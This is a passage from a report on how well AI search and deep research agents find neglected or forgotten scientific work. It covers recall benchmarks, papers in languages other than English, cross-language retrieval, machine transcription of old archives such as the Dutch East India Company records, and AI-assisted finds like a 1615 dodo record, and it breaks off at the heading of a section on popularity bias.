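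*TaxoBench* is a harder test. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) took 72 highly cited surveys of language-model research, gave seven deep research agents only the topic of each, and asked them to find the papers that the surveys organise, about 53 per survey. The best agent, OpenAI's o3, found 21%, and four of the seven found less than 7%. In 119 of the 504 runs, the agent found the survey itself, whose reference list contains the answers. In a repeat with three current agents, the best found 25%, but the newer agents gained mainly by listing more papers, which lowered their precision.

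Agents are much better at finding one particular paper than at finding everything on a subject. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,200 questions for *SAGE*, covering computer science, natural science, healthcare and the humanities. Half describe a single paper through clues such as its number of authors, the contents of a figure and the references it shares with another paper. With web search, GPT-5 identified the right paper 72% of the time. The other half ask for background reading on a research problem. On these, GPT-5's recall was 26%, weighted to count the two most relevant papers more heavily.

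Hu and colleagues also gave an open-source agent, DR Tulu, a fixed collection that was certain to contain the paper. The agent had identified about 47% of the single papers with web search, averaged over the four fields, and it identified 81% with keyword search over the fixed collection. Part of this gain reflects the smaller collection, which held at most 50,000 papers per field. With two embedding-based search tools, the agent identified 63% and 49%. It wrote its queries as strings of keywords, which suit keyword search but don't use the main strength of embeddings. On the background questions, the better embedding tool was slightly ahead of keyword search, with 33% against 31%. Finding a forgotten paper written in another field's vocabulary would depend on embedding search, which the agent's keyword queries undermine.

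### Papers that would have helped

*ScholarCatalyst* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the benchmark closest to the problem of neglected findings, tests whether search systems can find earlier papers that could have moved a project forward. Kim, Lee and colleagues recruited 184 researchers who had led 207 recent computer science projects. The researchers confirmed 894 questions describing what they had been trying to work out at the start. They then reviewed candidate papers and marked those that had helped or could have helped, including some they had not known about at the time. Each search system received a question and a collection of about 191,000 papers, limited to those published before the project's own paper.

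For questions about one part of a project, the researchers' own papers had not cited 44% of the works that the researchers marked as useful. Some of these works are surely neglected findings, but not all, because a researcher may know a paper and not cite it.

The best embedding search put 48% of the useful papers in its top 20. The best agent built on an older model, whose training ended before any of the projects were published, reached 42%. Agents built on Claude Fable 5.1, which may have seen the finished papers in training, reached about 50%. The embedding search probably has an unfair advantage, because Kim and colleagues used the same embedding model to choose which uncited papers to show the researchers, so useful papers that the model ranked low were less likely to enter the answer key. On the questions about a whole project, where nearly all the useful papers were ones the researchers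 had cited, one of the three agents built on older models matched the embedding search at 37%. Another reached 33%, and the third, which searched by matching text patterns, reached only 6%.

Similarity was a poor guide to usefulness. The papers that researchers rejected were at least as similar to the question as the ones they marked as useful, whether measured by shared words or by embeddings. An agent may be able to reason about why a dissimilar paper would help, but only if its search returns that paper, and the search ranks by similarity.

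Agents also discarded useful papers they had already found. For one question about the theoretical limits of step-by-step reasoning in language models, a deep research agent's first search returned two of the four useful papers, in first and fifth place. A second search returned one of them again. The agent then made about 20 more tool calls and left both papers out of its final ranking.

Agents differ in how often they find a useful paper but leave it out of their final list. One of the simpler agents found 46% of the useful papers during its searches and kept roughly 40% of the total in its final top 20, so it never saw most of the papers it missed. The deep research agent found about half and kept roughly a third of the total. Better selection would clearly help the deep research agent, but neither agent could get much beyond half without better searching.

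### Are reference lists a fair standard?

Low recall may be partly due to the human reference lists used to score the tools. Sahu and colleagues used a language-model judge, which rated only about half of human citations as even moderately relevant. The researchers explain that authors often cite standard methods and software, which don't indicate a paper's topic, and also cite people they know. About 5% of the references were to the authors' own work or that of their direct co-authors, some 2.5 times the rate in the best automated lists. Leaving out such references lowers a tool's recall without harming the user.

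This objection has limits. The judge had the full text of the citing paper but only the title and abstract of each cited one, and it was not pointed to the passage containing the citation. It could easily miss that an apparently unrelated paper had supplied a crucial idea. The automated systems also choose papers that are similar in topic, which is close to what the judge was scoring, so they were bound to score well. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that similarity in topic is not what makes a paper useful.

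Recall remains low even after a generous correction for irrelevant citations. In TaxoBench, o3 found about 11 of the 53 papers per survey, or 21%. If only 51% of the 53 were relevant, there would be 27 to find, and recall would be 41% if all 11 hits were among them. The real correction is probably smaller, because the survey's authors placed all 53 papers in a category of their subject, so these are not citations to software.

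The objection hardly applies to the Spanish plume figures, because an article either contains the phrase or does not. Articles that mention it only in passing are less important, but the tools did not do well at finding the 18 substantial ones either.

The Spanish plume list, though small, is also the most useful of these tests for old work. Most of ScholarCatalyst's collection dates from 2020 to 2024, SAGE's collections contain papers from 2020 or later and exclude very old humanities papers, and TaxoBench covers research on language models, which is nearly all recent. Codex's 28% for articles from before 2000, without a library login, is one of the few direct measurements of how well an AI tool handles older literature, where most forgotten findings are.

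## What do AI assistants miss in languages other than English?

Most tests of AI search tools use questions and documents in English, so their results may not hold for papers in other languages. Estimates of the share of science published in those languages range from under 2% to more than a third.

### Why the estimates differ

The lowest estimates of how much science is published in other languages come from the Web of Science. *Lost in Non-Translation* (Robakiewicz, Alvarez and colleagues, *GSA Today*, 2026) reports that 98.5% of geoscience papers from 2006 to 2015 were in English. *Science Across Languages* (Kleidermacher and Zou, 2025) gives about 98% for all peer-reviewed articles. Both figures come from a 2017 study by Weishu Liu, which counted only papers in the Web of Science. That index selects journals partly by how often researchers cite them, which favours journals in English,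 so the figures represent the index better than they represent science as a whole.

*Evaluating the Linguistic Coverage of OpenAlex* (Céspedes, Kozlowski and colleagues, 2024) compares the Web of Science with OpenAlex, which accepts almost anything with basic publication details. OpenAlex labels 75% of its articles from 2000 to 2020 as English. After 14 people checked the language of several thousand articles by hand, the estimated share in English fell to 68%.

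The highest estimate comes from *Languages Are Still a Major Barrier to Global Science*. Tatsuya Amano and two colleagues searched Google Scholar in 16 languages for documents from 2014 that matched the words "biodiversity" and "conservation". Of the 75,513 documents they found, 35.6% were not in English. Spanish was the second most common language, with 9,520 documents, followed by Portuguese, simplified Chinese and French.

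| Source | What it counted | Share not in English |
|---|---|---|
| Robakiewicz and colleagues | Geoscience papers in the Web of Science, 2006–2015 | 1.5% |
| Céspedes and colleagues | All articles in the Web of Science, 2000–2020 | 3.6% |
| Céspedes and colleagues | Articles in OpenAlex, 2000–2020, as labelled | 25% |
| Céspedes and colleagues | The same articles, corrected by hand checks | 32% |
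| *Languages Are Still a Major Barrier to Global Science* | Conservation documents in Google Scholar, 2014 | 35.6% |

The document types also differ. Google Scholar includes reports and theses, and about 19% of the items that Céspedes and colleagues checked in OpenAlex were not research articles. Conservation is also an unusually local subject, so the share is probably lower in a field like physics.

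Less of the older scientific literature is in English, even in selective indexes. In 1969, German, French and Russian together made up 16.6% of the papers in the Science Citation Index, according to Robakiewicz and colleagues. In this century, all languages other than English together have made up less than 5%. A count of recent papers therefore understates the language problem for forgotten findings, because many of them are old.

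### What the other papers contain

Many of these documents have no English title or abstract for an English search to match. In the 2016 study, Amano's team sampled 95 Spanish documents and 80 Japanese ones, and found that 48% of the Spanish documents and 35% of the Japanese ones had neither. More than half of those Spanish documents (26 of 46) were journal articles, books or theses.

Some of this work has no English equivalent. The latest estimates of Taiwan's population of the fairy pitta, a threatened bird, were available only in Chinese, and the global assessment of the species did not use them. Most information on Japan's endemic and threatened bats is available only in Japanese, according to *Growth of non‐English‐language literature on biodiversity conservation*.

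A much larger study, *Tapping into non-English-language science for the conservation of global biodiversity* (Amano, Berdejo-Espinola and colleagues, 2021), then measured what such papers add. The team screened 419,679 papers from 326 journals in 16 languages for studies that tested whether a conservation measure works, such as protecting a bird's nesting sites. They found 1,234 non-English studies. Another 4,412 studies in English met the same criteria, so the non-English papers made up about 22% of the combined evidence.

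The non-English studies also covered different places and species. The researchers divided the map into squares of two degrees of latitude and longitude. English studies covered 952 squares, and studies in other languages added 238 (25% more). The non-English studies also added evidence on species that no English study had covered: 217 birds (32% more), 64 mammals (9%) and nine amphibians (5%).

The common suspicion that these studies are weaker was largely right. In 10 of the 16 languages, they were significantly more likely than English studies to use less robust designs, such as measuring a site only after the intervention, without a comparison. Spanish and Portuguese studies were about as robust as English ones. Even a weak study may be worth having if it is the only one on a species, but an assistant that retrieves it should also report how weak it is.

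### Getting into the index

Robakiewicz and colleagues discuss a 1967 study of the deposits in the Nile valley, published in Russian by the Soviet geologist I. S. Chumakov, which described a gorge buried beneath the site of the Aswan High Dam. English-speaking geologists knew almost nothing about the gorge, and learned of it only because Chumakov happened to come across the work of a deep-sea drilling expedition. In 1973 the expedition's English report included a summary by Chumakov, but many details remained only in the Russian original.

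Suppose a geologist who had never seen the summary asked an AI research assistant, in English, what lies beneath the dam. The assistant would have a better chance of finding the Russian study if it searched OpenAlex instead of the Web of Science, since the share of French and German papers is about four times as large in OpenAlex as in the Web of Science, and the share of Korean papers is about 60 times as large.

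OpenAlex often mislabels the language of a paper. Céspedes and colleagues estimate that it labels about 5.5 million Chinese articles, 4 million Russian ones and 3.6 million Korean ones as English. The label is based only on the abstract, or on the title if there is no abstract, and many papers in other languages have English versions of both.

This error mainly affects people looking specifically for Russian work, because a search in English can still match the English abstract. OpenAlex contains nearly three times as many Russian articles as it labels Russian, so a search restricted to that label would find only about a third of them. The share for Chinese is also about a third.

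An English search may not find a paper written in another language, even if the paper has an English title. Amano had published six peer-reviewed papers in Japanese, all with English titles. Google Scholar failed to find four of them when he searched for their English titles, but found all six by their Japanese titles.

### Searching across languages

When the query and the paper are in different languages, keyword search can match little more than names and acronyms. Embeddings should do better, because they can match a French sentence to its English equivalent.

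Valentini, Kozlowski and Larivière (2025), in *CLIRudit*, tested both on 16,389 French titles and abstracts from Érudit, a Canadian publishing platform. Most authors there also supply English keywords. The researchers combined each paper's keywords three at a time to make English queries, and checked whether the paper appeared in the first 100 results.

| Method | Recall in the top 100 |
|---|---|
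| Keyword search, no translation | 42% |
| Keyword search, query translated into French | 71% |
| Keyword search, documents translated into English | 83% |
| Best embedding model, no translation | 90% |

The best embedding model did no better with human translations of the papers, so the language difference barely affected its results. Translating the documents worked better than translating the query, because a few keywords give a translator little context. In one query, "beck" referred to a sociologist, but the translator turned it into *appel*, French for "call". In another, it changed "fair innings", which the French abstract had kept in English, into *juste part*.

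These results are encouraging, but every document in the collection was in French. The search system therefore never had to rank a French paper against a similar English one for an English query, as it would in a real index.

*ChemCLIR-Bench* (Astaraki, Khodadad and colleagues, 2026) tested eight embedding models on a mixed collection of chemical patents in five languages. The best model found 72% of relevant documents in its top 10 results when they were in the language of the question, and 53% when they were in another language. For questions in English, it found 69% of the English documents but only 18% of the German ones. On the larger of the two collections, another model found 73% of same-language documents but only 9% of those in other languages, so a model that scores well within one language may still do badly across languages.

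Model size may explain part of the difference. All eight models in the patent test had fewer than a billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers), while the best model in the French test had nearly eight billion. A larger model might do better on the patents, but the mixed collection is more like the index a real assistant searches.

Researchers disagree about why English documents tend to rank highest. In *Enhancing Multilingual RAG Systems with Debiased Language Preference-Guided Query Fusion*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program retrieves documents and a language model answers from them. They argue that the apparent preference for English is mostly an artefact of the usual test questions, whose answers are in English Wikipedia. After correcting for this, they conclude that search models mainly favour documents in the query's language.

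Their corrected scores only partly support this. Documents in the query's language scored highest for four of the eight languages listed, including English, Chinese and Japanese. For French, Italian and Spanish queries, English documents still scored highest. Both explanations put English documents ahead of the Russian study for the geologist who asks about Aswan in English.

The finding suggests a simple remedy of searching in Russian as well. A language model can do this for a person who reads no Russian and could not easily do it alone.

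### Do agents search in the right language?

Direct tests of deep research agents on scientific papers in languages other than English are hard to find. The closest tests use general questions about people, places and events.

Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research*, started with 830 English questions and a fixed collection of documents containing the answers. They translated the supporting documents into 11 other languages, including German, Japanese and Zulu, so that the evidence for most questions was no longer in English. The best agent's accuracy fell from 64.7% to 42.3% when it searched with embeddings, and from 45.1% to 17.5% when it searched by keyword.

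More searching helped, but not enough to make up for the change of language. One small agent averaged about 29 searches per question to reach 15.2% accuracy on the translated evidence. It had reached the same accuracy with two searches on the original English evidence.

Lu and colleagues also gave three of the agents all the supporting documents, so they didn't need to search. Translating the documents then lowered one agent's accuracy by only 4.7 points, compared with 20.6 points when it had to search. The other two lost 9.4 and 12.8 points when given the documents, and more than 20 when they had to search. Most of the loss therefore seems to happen during the search.

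Results varied greatly by language. One agent answered 28% of the questions whose evidence was in German but only 4% of those whose evidence was in Japanese. Each language had its own set of only about 70 questions, so some of this variation may come from differences in how hard the questions were.

An agent on the live web can also choose which language to search in. *CocoonBench* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 200 tasks that require clues in at least two languages. One task leads to the town of Čelinac through a church named only in French in the researchers' data and a person named only in Serbian. Ten models searched with Google, and their average scores ranged from 33.8% to 69.7%, with Claude Opus 4.8 the highest.

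In 37.8% of the errors that the researchers could classify, the model tried some of the right languages but not all of them. In 22.2%, it switched to languages that didn't help. It stayed in the language of the question or got stuck in English in only 5.8%.

This is a serious problem for neglected findings because the searcher doesn't know which language they are in. An agent researching the geology of Aswan would have an obvious reason to search in Arabic, but it would search in Russian only if it connected Aswan with the Soviet engineers who helped build the dam.

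### Which source does the assistant cite?

An AI assistant can find a paper and still not cite it in its answer. In *Linguistic Nepotism*, Ki, Carpuat and colleagues (2025) gave six open models an English question, a set of relevant documents and a sentence from an answer, then checked which document each model would cite for the sentence. They repeated the test with the correct document translated into another language and everything else unchanged.

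Accuracy fell for every model and every language, by an average of 8 points for Spanish, about 10 for Russian and 24 for Swahili. In a second experiment, models given one relevant and one irrelevant document chose the irrelevant one more often when only that one was in English. A scientist using such a model could therefore get an answer that cites an English source that doesn't support it, instead of the paper that does.

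The questions covered everyday topics, such as how a phone's fingerprint lock works, and the translations came from Google Translate. Today's best models are also stronger than the ones tested and may lose less. When the question itself was in another language, the models tended to favour documents in that language, much as Park and colleagues found for search.

AI models don't always favour English sources. *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) describes tests in which sources in different languages contradicted each other. Models from both Western and Asian developers tended to be biased towards Chinese sources and against Russian ones. This bias could put a Russian study at a disadvantage when it contradicts an assumption in later English papers.

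Commercial chatbots cite mostly English sources, at least on news. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that English Wikipedia was the most cited source, although most of the six regions tested were not English-speaking. The researchers saw a similar pattern with Hindi and attributed it to search, which returned mainly English pages that the models then used faithfully. If search is the usual cause, telling a model to treat all languages equally would achieve little.

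### How much gets lost in translation?

AI does best at the reading step. Kleidermacher and Zou had GPT-4o translate six scientific articles, on subjects from medicine to archaeology, into 28 languages. The model wrote 50 multiple-choice questions about each original and answered them using only the translation. It scored 95.9% on average, compared with 97.3% when it used the English originals. The lowest average was 91.7%, for Tamil. Much of the gap may have come from translating the questions, because the average rose to 97.2% when the questions stayed in English.

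Fifteen scientists also read translations of their own papers into their native languages. All but one reported few or no problems with how the translation conveyed the original information. But five of the 15 said the model had translated technical terms their colleagues would leave in English, and others found terms it had translated wrongly.

The study translated recent articles out of English, but recovering a forgotten paper means translating into English, often from an old text with terms that have since changed. The same model translated the articles, wrote the questions and answered them, so it might have missed its own mistakes. Still, GPT-4o is now far behind the best models, so today's systems should translate better.

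Robakiewicz and colleagues are more cautious, warning that translation software is designed to produce fluent sentences and can change the scientific meaning without any visible sign, so they want experts to check the results. They also say general language models are usually thought to translate less well than dedicated tools such as Google Translate, but Kleidermacher and Zou found almost no difference between the two on their quiz.

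A mistranslated term may hinder a search more than a reader, because a reader can use the rest of the paper to work out what the term means, while a search may depend on that term alone. Robakiewicz and colleagues' second example of lost research is the Chinese idea of *diwa*, which Chen Guoda wrote about in 1956. The term describes an old, stable part of a continent that has become active again, and English-speaking geologists later discussed much the same idea under the name "metacraton". The reference list in Robakiewicz and colleagues' paper translates the theory's Chinese name as "Geodesic Doctrine". Geodesics are shortest paths on a surface and have nothing to do with the theory, so a geologist searching for metacratons would be unlikely to find a paper under that title.

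### Would better translation be enough?

Robakiewicz and colleagues argue that AI translation could bring much forgotten work back into use. The opposing view is that AI systems rely on indexes and training data dominated by English, so work in other languages will stay as hidden as before.

The optimists are largely right that AI assistants can help people read foreign-language papers, at least in widely used languages. Someone who has a Russian paper but can't read Russian can now get a decent idea of its contents in minutes, much as GPT-5 made the German proof behind Erdős problem #1043 readable.

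The evidence suggests that AI assistants have trouble finding documents in languages other than English. In a test by Lu and colleagues, agents lost much more accuracy when they had to find foreign-language documents than when they only had to read them.

But translating papers before indexing them can also improve the search itself. In the French test, translating titles and abstracts into English raised what keyword search found from 42% to 83%. Each paper needs translating only once, and the original wording can be kept alongside the translation in case a term is mistranslated. Running each query in several languages would also help, particularly when the user can guess which language a paper is in.

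Language models could also take over much of the screening that makes this literature laborious to use. In the 2021 conservation study, only about one paper in 340 was relevant, and the project needed more than 60 researchers, including speakers of many languages. A model could make the first pass and leave the doubtful cases to people, though somebody would need to test how many relevant papers it rejected in each language.

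Robakiewicz and colleagues propose a different solution, an open repository where geologists could share important old papers and work together to correct machine translations of them. This would help with papers like Chumakov's, which at least a few people remember, but much less with a paper that everyone has forgotten, because nobody would know to submit it.

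## What can AI find in science that was never turned into digital text?

A translation program needs digital text, and a lot of old science isn't in that form yet. It is in field notebooks, ships' logs, specimen labels, weather registers and grey literature, which includes theses, government reports and other documents issued without a journal or commercial publisher. AI models have recently become much better at reading such pages. Digital Humanities Now's *Seeing Old Science* (2025) suggests that this improvement may matter even more for the sciences than for the humanities.

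### Four states of a document

What a search can do with a document depends on its state:

| State | What can reach it |
|---|---|
| Paper only | A search of the catalogue, then a visit |
| Scanned images | A search of the catalogue, or a model that reads the pages one by one |
| Scans with machine-read text | Keyword or embedding search of every page |
| Structured data, such as a table of dated temperatures | Filters, sorting and calculation |

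A catalogue entry usually describes a whole box or volume, so a search for one event recorded inside it will normally fail. In the Spanish plume test, the tools also missed many older articles in the journal *Weather* that were online only as scanned images.

Machine-read text isn't always enough either. Zhang (2023), in *Use of artificial intelligence (AI) in historical records transcription*, calls old weather documents "hidden treasures" for studying climate. But climatologists need each temperature attached to a date and place, so a transcription that jumbles a register's columns is nearly useless to them. Sometimes the obstacle is trivial. The website meteoritehistory.info warns that copying text from its old meteorite reports in a browser splits the words onto separate lines.

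The scrolls that Vesuvius buried at Herculaneum in AD 79 are too fragile to unroll, so researchers are using particle accelerators and AI to unwrap and read them virtually, according to National Geographic's *Inside the stunning recovery of the lost Herculaneum Scrolls* (2026).

Reliable totals for each state are hard to find, whether for journals, theses or field notebooks. The archive of the Dutch East India Company, which traded across Asia from 1602 to 1799, gives some idea of the proportions. It has about 25 million pages. The GLOBALISE project has concentrated on just over five million of them, the letters and papers that the company's staff in Asia sent home, according to Historisch Nieuwsblad's *Verborgen verhalen in het VOC-archief* (2026), an interview with the project's leader, Matthias van Rossum. The project is unusually well funded, yet its text covers only about a fifth of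 the archive.

### How a machine reads a page

Optical character recognition (OCR) software finds the lines of text on a page and identifies each letter by its shape. Print is fairly easy because each letter looks much the same every time. American University's *Gemini as Transcriber?* explains that OCR has handled print reasonably well for decades but struggled with cursive handwriting. Old print can still be difficult when the paper has decayed or the typeface is unusual.

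The older approach to reading handwriting was to divide the page into segments and run a specialised recognition model on each. The best-known system, Transkribus, gets about 8% of characters wrong on English documents, or around 3% after the user supplies dozens of pages of sample transcriptions, according to the historian Mark Humphries. Humphries (2025), in *Gemini 3 Solves Handwriting Recognition and it’s a Bitter Lesson*, also describes the newer approach of giving a general language model a picture of the page and asking it to transcribe the text.

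He and a colleague, Lianne Leddy, tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 50 English-language documents from the 18th and 19th centuries. It misread 1.67% of characters, or 0.69% not counting errors in capitals and punctuation, which searches usually ignore. The cost was about one cent a page. The sample was small, and results may be poorer for other languages or worse handwriting. *CHURRO* (2025), a study of text recognition in many languages, shows a much worse failure, in which a model that could not read an 18th-century Dutch letter wrote "Dit is een brief" ("This is a letter") instead.

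A language model predicts each word partly from the words around it. This helps it read a smudged letter, but it also pushes rare spellings towards common ones. Humphries (2026), in *When Models Disagree...Transcription Accuracy Improves Significantly*, compared Gemini's transcription with those of two other models and had a person check every word where they differed. This caught 106 of the 139 remaining errors in about 10,000 words. All three models had made the same mistake in the other 33 cases, and about a third of those were corrected spellings, such as "Moose" where the writer had put "Mooss". This kind of correction would matter more for a term that a forgotten author had coined, since an unfamiliar word looks much like a spelling mistake.

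Misread numbers can be harder to notice than misspelt words, because the surrounding text rarely shows whether a thermometer read 14 or 19 degrees.

Many collections also have text produced by older optical character recognition (OCR) software. In *ICDAR 2026 HIPE-OCRepair Competition on LLM-Assisted OCR Post-Correction for Historical Documents*, Ehrmann, Boros and colleagues (2026) call this backlog "OCR debt" and argue that most institutions can't afford to process millions of pages again. A cheaper option is to have a language model correct the existing text without looking at the scans. They tested this in a competition with four teams and found that the models could improve the text considerably but tended to change text that was already correct, especially on pages with few errors.

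### From misread letters to missed searches

Suppose the software misreads 2% of characters, and each error is independent of the others. A 12-letter term survives only if all 12 letters do, so the chance that a keyword search can match it is

0.98¹² ≈ 0.78

A search for the exact term would miss about 22% of its appearances, even though 98% of the characters are correct. The same calculation with measured error rates gives:

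| Text | Characters misread | 12-letter term intact |
|---|---|---|
| English handwriting read by Gemini 3 Pro | 0.69% | 92% |
| English-language newspapers in the competition | 3.0% | 69% |
| Front pages of a Swiss newspaper, 1780–1947, in blackletter type | 9.9% | 29% |

The last two figures are from Ehrmann and colleagues, who removed documents with more than 15% of characters wrong. Results for the most error-filled text in real collections will therefore be worse.

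A search is more likely to find a document that repeats the term. If the term appears three times, there is about a 99% chance (1 − 0.22³) that at least one instance will be intact at a 2% error rate. A search would therefore easily find an article about dodos, but it would have a 22% chance of missing a log that mentions them once.

Real errors aren't independent. If they were, Gemini's character error rate of 0.69% would put a mistake in about 3.4% of five-letter words, but Humphries found that it got only 1.33% of words wrong. The errors must be clustered, so the formula somewhat overstates the chance that an average word is wrong. It also overstates how much repeated mentions help, because three mentions on the same damaged page may all be illegible.

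Van Rossum says the GLOBALISE transcriptions are "90 to 95 percent" accurate. A search will match most words if that figure refers to words, but if it refers to characters, a 12-letter term would be transcribed correctly only 28 to 54% of the time.

Historical spelling makes keyword search even less reliable. Embedding search can help with both garbled words and old spellings, because the rest of the sentence may be enough to identify the subject.

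### The dodo in the ship's log

In autumn 2026 the historian Benjamin Breen used this approach to look for records of the dodo, the flightless bird of Mauritius that died out in the 17th century. His blog post *Using Opus 5.5 to discover a new eyewitness record of the dodo* (Breen, 2026) describes the search. He turned the GLOBALISE transcriptions into embeddings and had Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 search them. Copies of the model read the candidate passages in parallel and ranked them for him to review.

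Dodo specialists already knew about most of what came back, but apparently not about a log from 1615, probably kept by Isbrant Cornelisz van Petten, captain of the *Wapen van Amsterdam*. The ship stopped at Mauritius that April, and the crew caught tortoises, dodos, geese and parrots. Breen's post spells the Dutch word for dodos two ways, *dodeersen* and *dodersen*, so an exact keyword search could easily have missed the log.

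Breen himself searched a 2013 book on the dodo and specialist articles, and found no earlier mention of the log. The log helps to fill a gap between 1611 and 1616 in the known timeline. He published a picture of the manuscript and asked readers who know early modern Dutch to correct his transcription and translation. He considers the result publishable but "not exactly earth-shattering". That seems right, since nobody doubted that there were dodos on Mauritius in 1615.

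The same search found a probable reference to the red rail, another extinct bird from the island. An account from 1638 mentions *velthoenderen*, or "field-hens", a word that specialists already thought meant red rails. Later researchers apparently overlooked the passage because a French scholar had mistranslated the word as "partridges" in 1890. The model found the reference by reading the Dutch text.

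A third, more speculative lead is a 1616 record in which a Portuguese Jesuit describes an "ostrich" from Mauritius, where there were no ostriches. Specialists already suspected that the bird was a dodo. According to Múlt-kor's *Kihalt madarak vadászatának nyomait találta meg a mesterséges intelligencia* (2026), it might be connected with a dodo that the artist Ustad Mansur painted at the Mughal court in India, but someone would still have to establish the bird's route.

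People were making such finds before AI. In 2017 Ria Winters, Julian Hume and M. Leenstra reported the rediscovery of a lost 1631 manuscript describing the animals of Mauritius, according to an abstract that Ruhe posted on a birdwatching forum. An archivist had published a transcript in 1887, which gave those researchers a lead, while there was no comparable lead to the 1615 log.

### A meteorite, rhinoceroses and eruptions

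A week after Breen's post, the software engineer Jesse Waites reported using a similar method on many questions at once. Waites (2026), in *I Pointed AI at 400 Years of Historical Archives*, describes how it worked:

1. A deep research agent suggested 13 historical questions that existing online records might answer.
2. His computer turned 4.35 million pages of the Dutch company's archive into embeddings for 5.7 million passages, which took twelve hours. He also searched digitised newspapers and a few ships' logbooks.
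3. A small, cheap model answered narrow questions about each search result, such as whether an animal was real and wild. Reading 59,000 mentions of elephants cost about three dollars.
4. A larger model read the few dozen passages that remained, translated them and extracted dates and places.
5. An AI agent compared the transcription with the scan of the original page, and Waites checked specialists' catalogues before calling anything new.

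Waites's first find was in a newspaper printed in Java in December 1812. It reprinted a letter from an officer in western India, who reported that a stone of at least four pounds had fallen "from a Thunder-cloud" on 6 August. Waites could find no record of this fall in the catalogues.

That is a good lead, but it is a second-hand report of a stone that nobody has examined. A volume from the 1840s, held by the Qatar Digital Library, includes a witness's account of a meteorite fall in India. The witness sent the largest fragments with the account, and a meteorite specialist could do much more with those fragments than with a letter.

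Waites also reported three lost rhinoceroses and several unrecorded eruptions. Not every question produced a result. The list of 13 questions included vanished ships and the location of a large eruption in 1808, but neither appears in his closing summary, which Belshaw (2026) quotes in *The sheer volume of untapped knowledge sitting in public archives is staggering*.

His best idea was to test the search on 15 events he knew were there, including Breen's dodo and the eruptions of Laki in 1783 and Tambora in 1815, before he looked for anything new. It found all 15, but that result is still compatible with a true recall of only about 82%. Large eruptions also leave many records, so they are much easier to find than an event that one clerk mentioned once. Breen's dodo was therefore the most informative of the three tests he names, and a longer list of such single mentions would give a better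 idea of what the search misses.

### What makes a question suitable

Breen's *AI labs need to start funding historical research* (2026) gives conditions under which current models do well on historical problems. Experts should already have identified the problems, and the data should be "fully digitized and accessible". The work should suit the models' strengths, such as reading several languages or searching large collections, and should benefit from the models writing their own code. He considers it most important that someone can clearly prove or disprove the answer.

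The dodo meets all of these conditions well, partly because it is so famous. Earlier scholars had already established where the known records were, which names sailors used for the bird, and which years had no sightings. For an obscure beetle, a model would have none of this to work from, and nobody would know whether a 1615 record was new. Under these conditions, AI is more likely to find new facts about well-studied subjects than about neglected ones.

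Breen also discusses a case in which people had to do the archive work first. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra deciphered a German army message from 1941 that earlier attempts had failed to decipher. It appears to have used a note by the codebreaking historian Frode Weierud, who had announced in July 2026 that research in Germany's federal archive had turned up related messages. Weierud could not tell whether the model had reached the archive's digitised files or found copies elsewhere. Either way, it probably would not have looked for the messages without the note.

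### Who decides what to scan

Archives, libraries, research teams and their funders decide what to digitise, and they start with what they expect people to use. GLOBALISE began with the letters from Asia because van Rossum considers them the richest part of the company's archive. That is a sensible choice, but it leaves the other pages for later, and nobody can be sure what is in them.

Such a project can still uncover things within the part it covers. The company's archive is arranged by place, so researchers used to have to guess where a subject would appear. The new transcriptions revealed what happened to the exiled sons of Surapati, the leader of a revolt on Java. This information was in a part of the archive where nobody would have expected to find it.

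Copyright restricts the choice further. The company's records are far too old to be affected, which is probably one reason the autumn finds date from the 17th to the early 19th century. In much of Europe copyright lasts 70 years after the author's death, so the field notebooks of a scientist who died in 1990 will be protected until the end of 2060. Google Books began scanning the collections of large libraries in 2004, and a US appeals court ruled in 2015 that Google could make copyrighted books searchable and show short extracts without permission. An assistant may therefore learn that a report from the 1950s contains a certain word but be unable to read the page.

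Machine reading has become a much smaller part of the cost of digitizing archives. At Humphries' price of one cent a page, transcribing the roughly 20 million pages outside GLOBALISE's selection would cost about $200,000, if they had all been scanned and the model could read the handwriting. Scanning fragile volumes, checking the results and keeping them online would probably cost far more. AI has made it harder for some archives to keep their collections online. Hoyt (2026) reports in *AI and Archives. Breakdowns and Breakthroughs* that programs collecting training data for language models have repeatedly knocked out the search engine of a film and media archive in Wisconsin.

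### What happens to the rest

As digitised records become easier to search, researchers have less reason to travel to see undigitised ones. *Reading for Structure* makes the related point that the effort of processing a document often determines whether historians use it. AI greatly reduces that effort for scanned pages but barely reduces it for paper records, so the gap in how much researchers use them should grow. This is an inference, because direct measurements of whether researchers now consult less paper are hard to find. Researchers could instead consult more paper if they find something interesting in a scanned record and then go to see the unscanned volumes beside it.

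Assistants built into archives could make the problem worse. Khosrowi's *AI assistants in the archive and the lure of instant history* describes how they answer questions in ordinary language from an index of the holdings, and how their makers promote them as a source of answers about the past as well as a way to find documents. A fluent answer can easily sound as if it covers the whole archive, whereas a user looking at a list of documents is more likely to remember that there may be others.

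The Dutch company's archive shows how misleading this could be. If a record is equally likely to be on any of the 25 million pages, a search of the five million that GLOBALISE selected has at most a 20% chance of finding it. Even if the transcription and the search were perfect, finding nothing would only lower a 10% chance that the record exists to about 8%.

Archives could show what share of their holdings each search covered. They could also scan a few boxes chosen at random alongside the ones they expect to be popular. If specialists found as much of value in the random boxes as in the others, archives would have a strong reason to change what they scan next.

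## Do AI assistants favour papers that are already well known?

A searchable paper can stay neglected if AI assistants keep recommending others. In 1968, the sociologist Robert Merton named the self-reinforcing advantage of well-known work the Matthew effect, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who already have plenty receive more. Scientists read what other scientists cite and then cite it themselves, so a paper with a small early lead in citations can end up far ahead of an equally good one.

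A paper may be famous because it is good, so an assistant that recommends it isn't necessarily showing the Matthew effect. To separate the influence of fame from that of quality, researchers can compare a model's choices with those of human authors in the same situation, or change the signs of fame while keeping the paper's content the same.

An assistant could favour well-known papers when it recalls them from memory or when it chooses among search results. Models clearly do so when they answer from memory, but the evidence on how they choose among search results is more mixed.

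### References from memory

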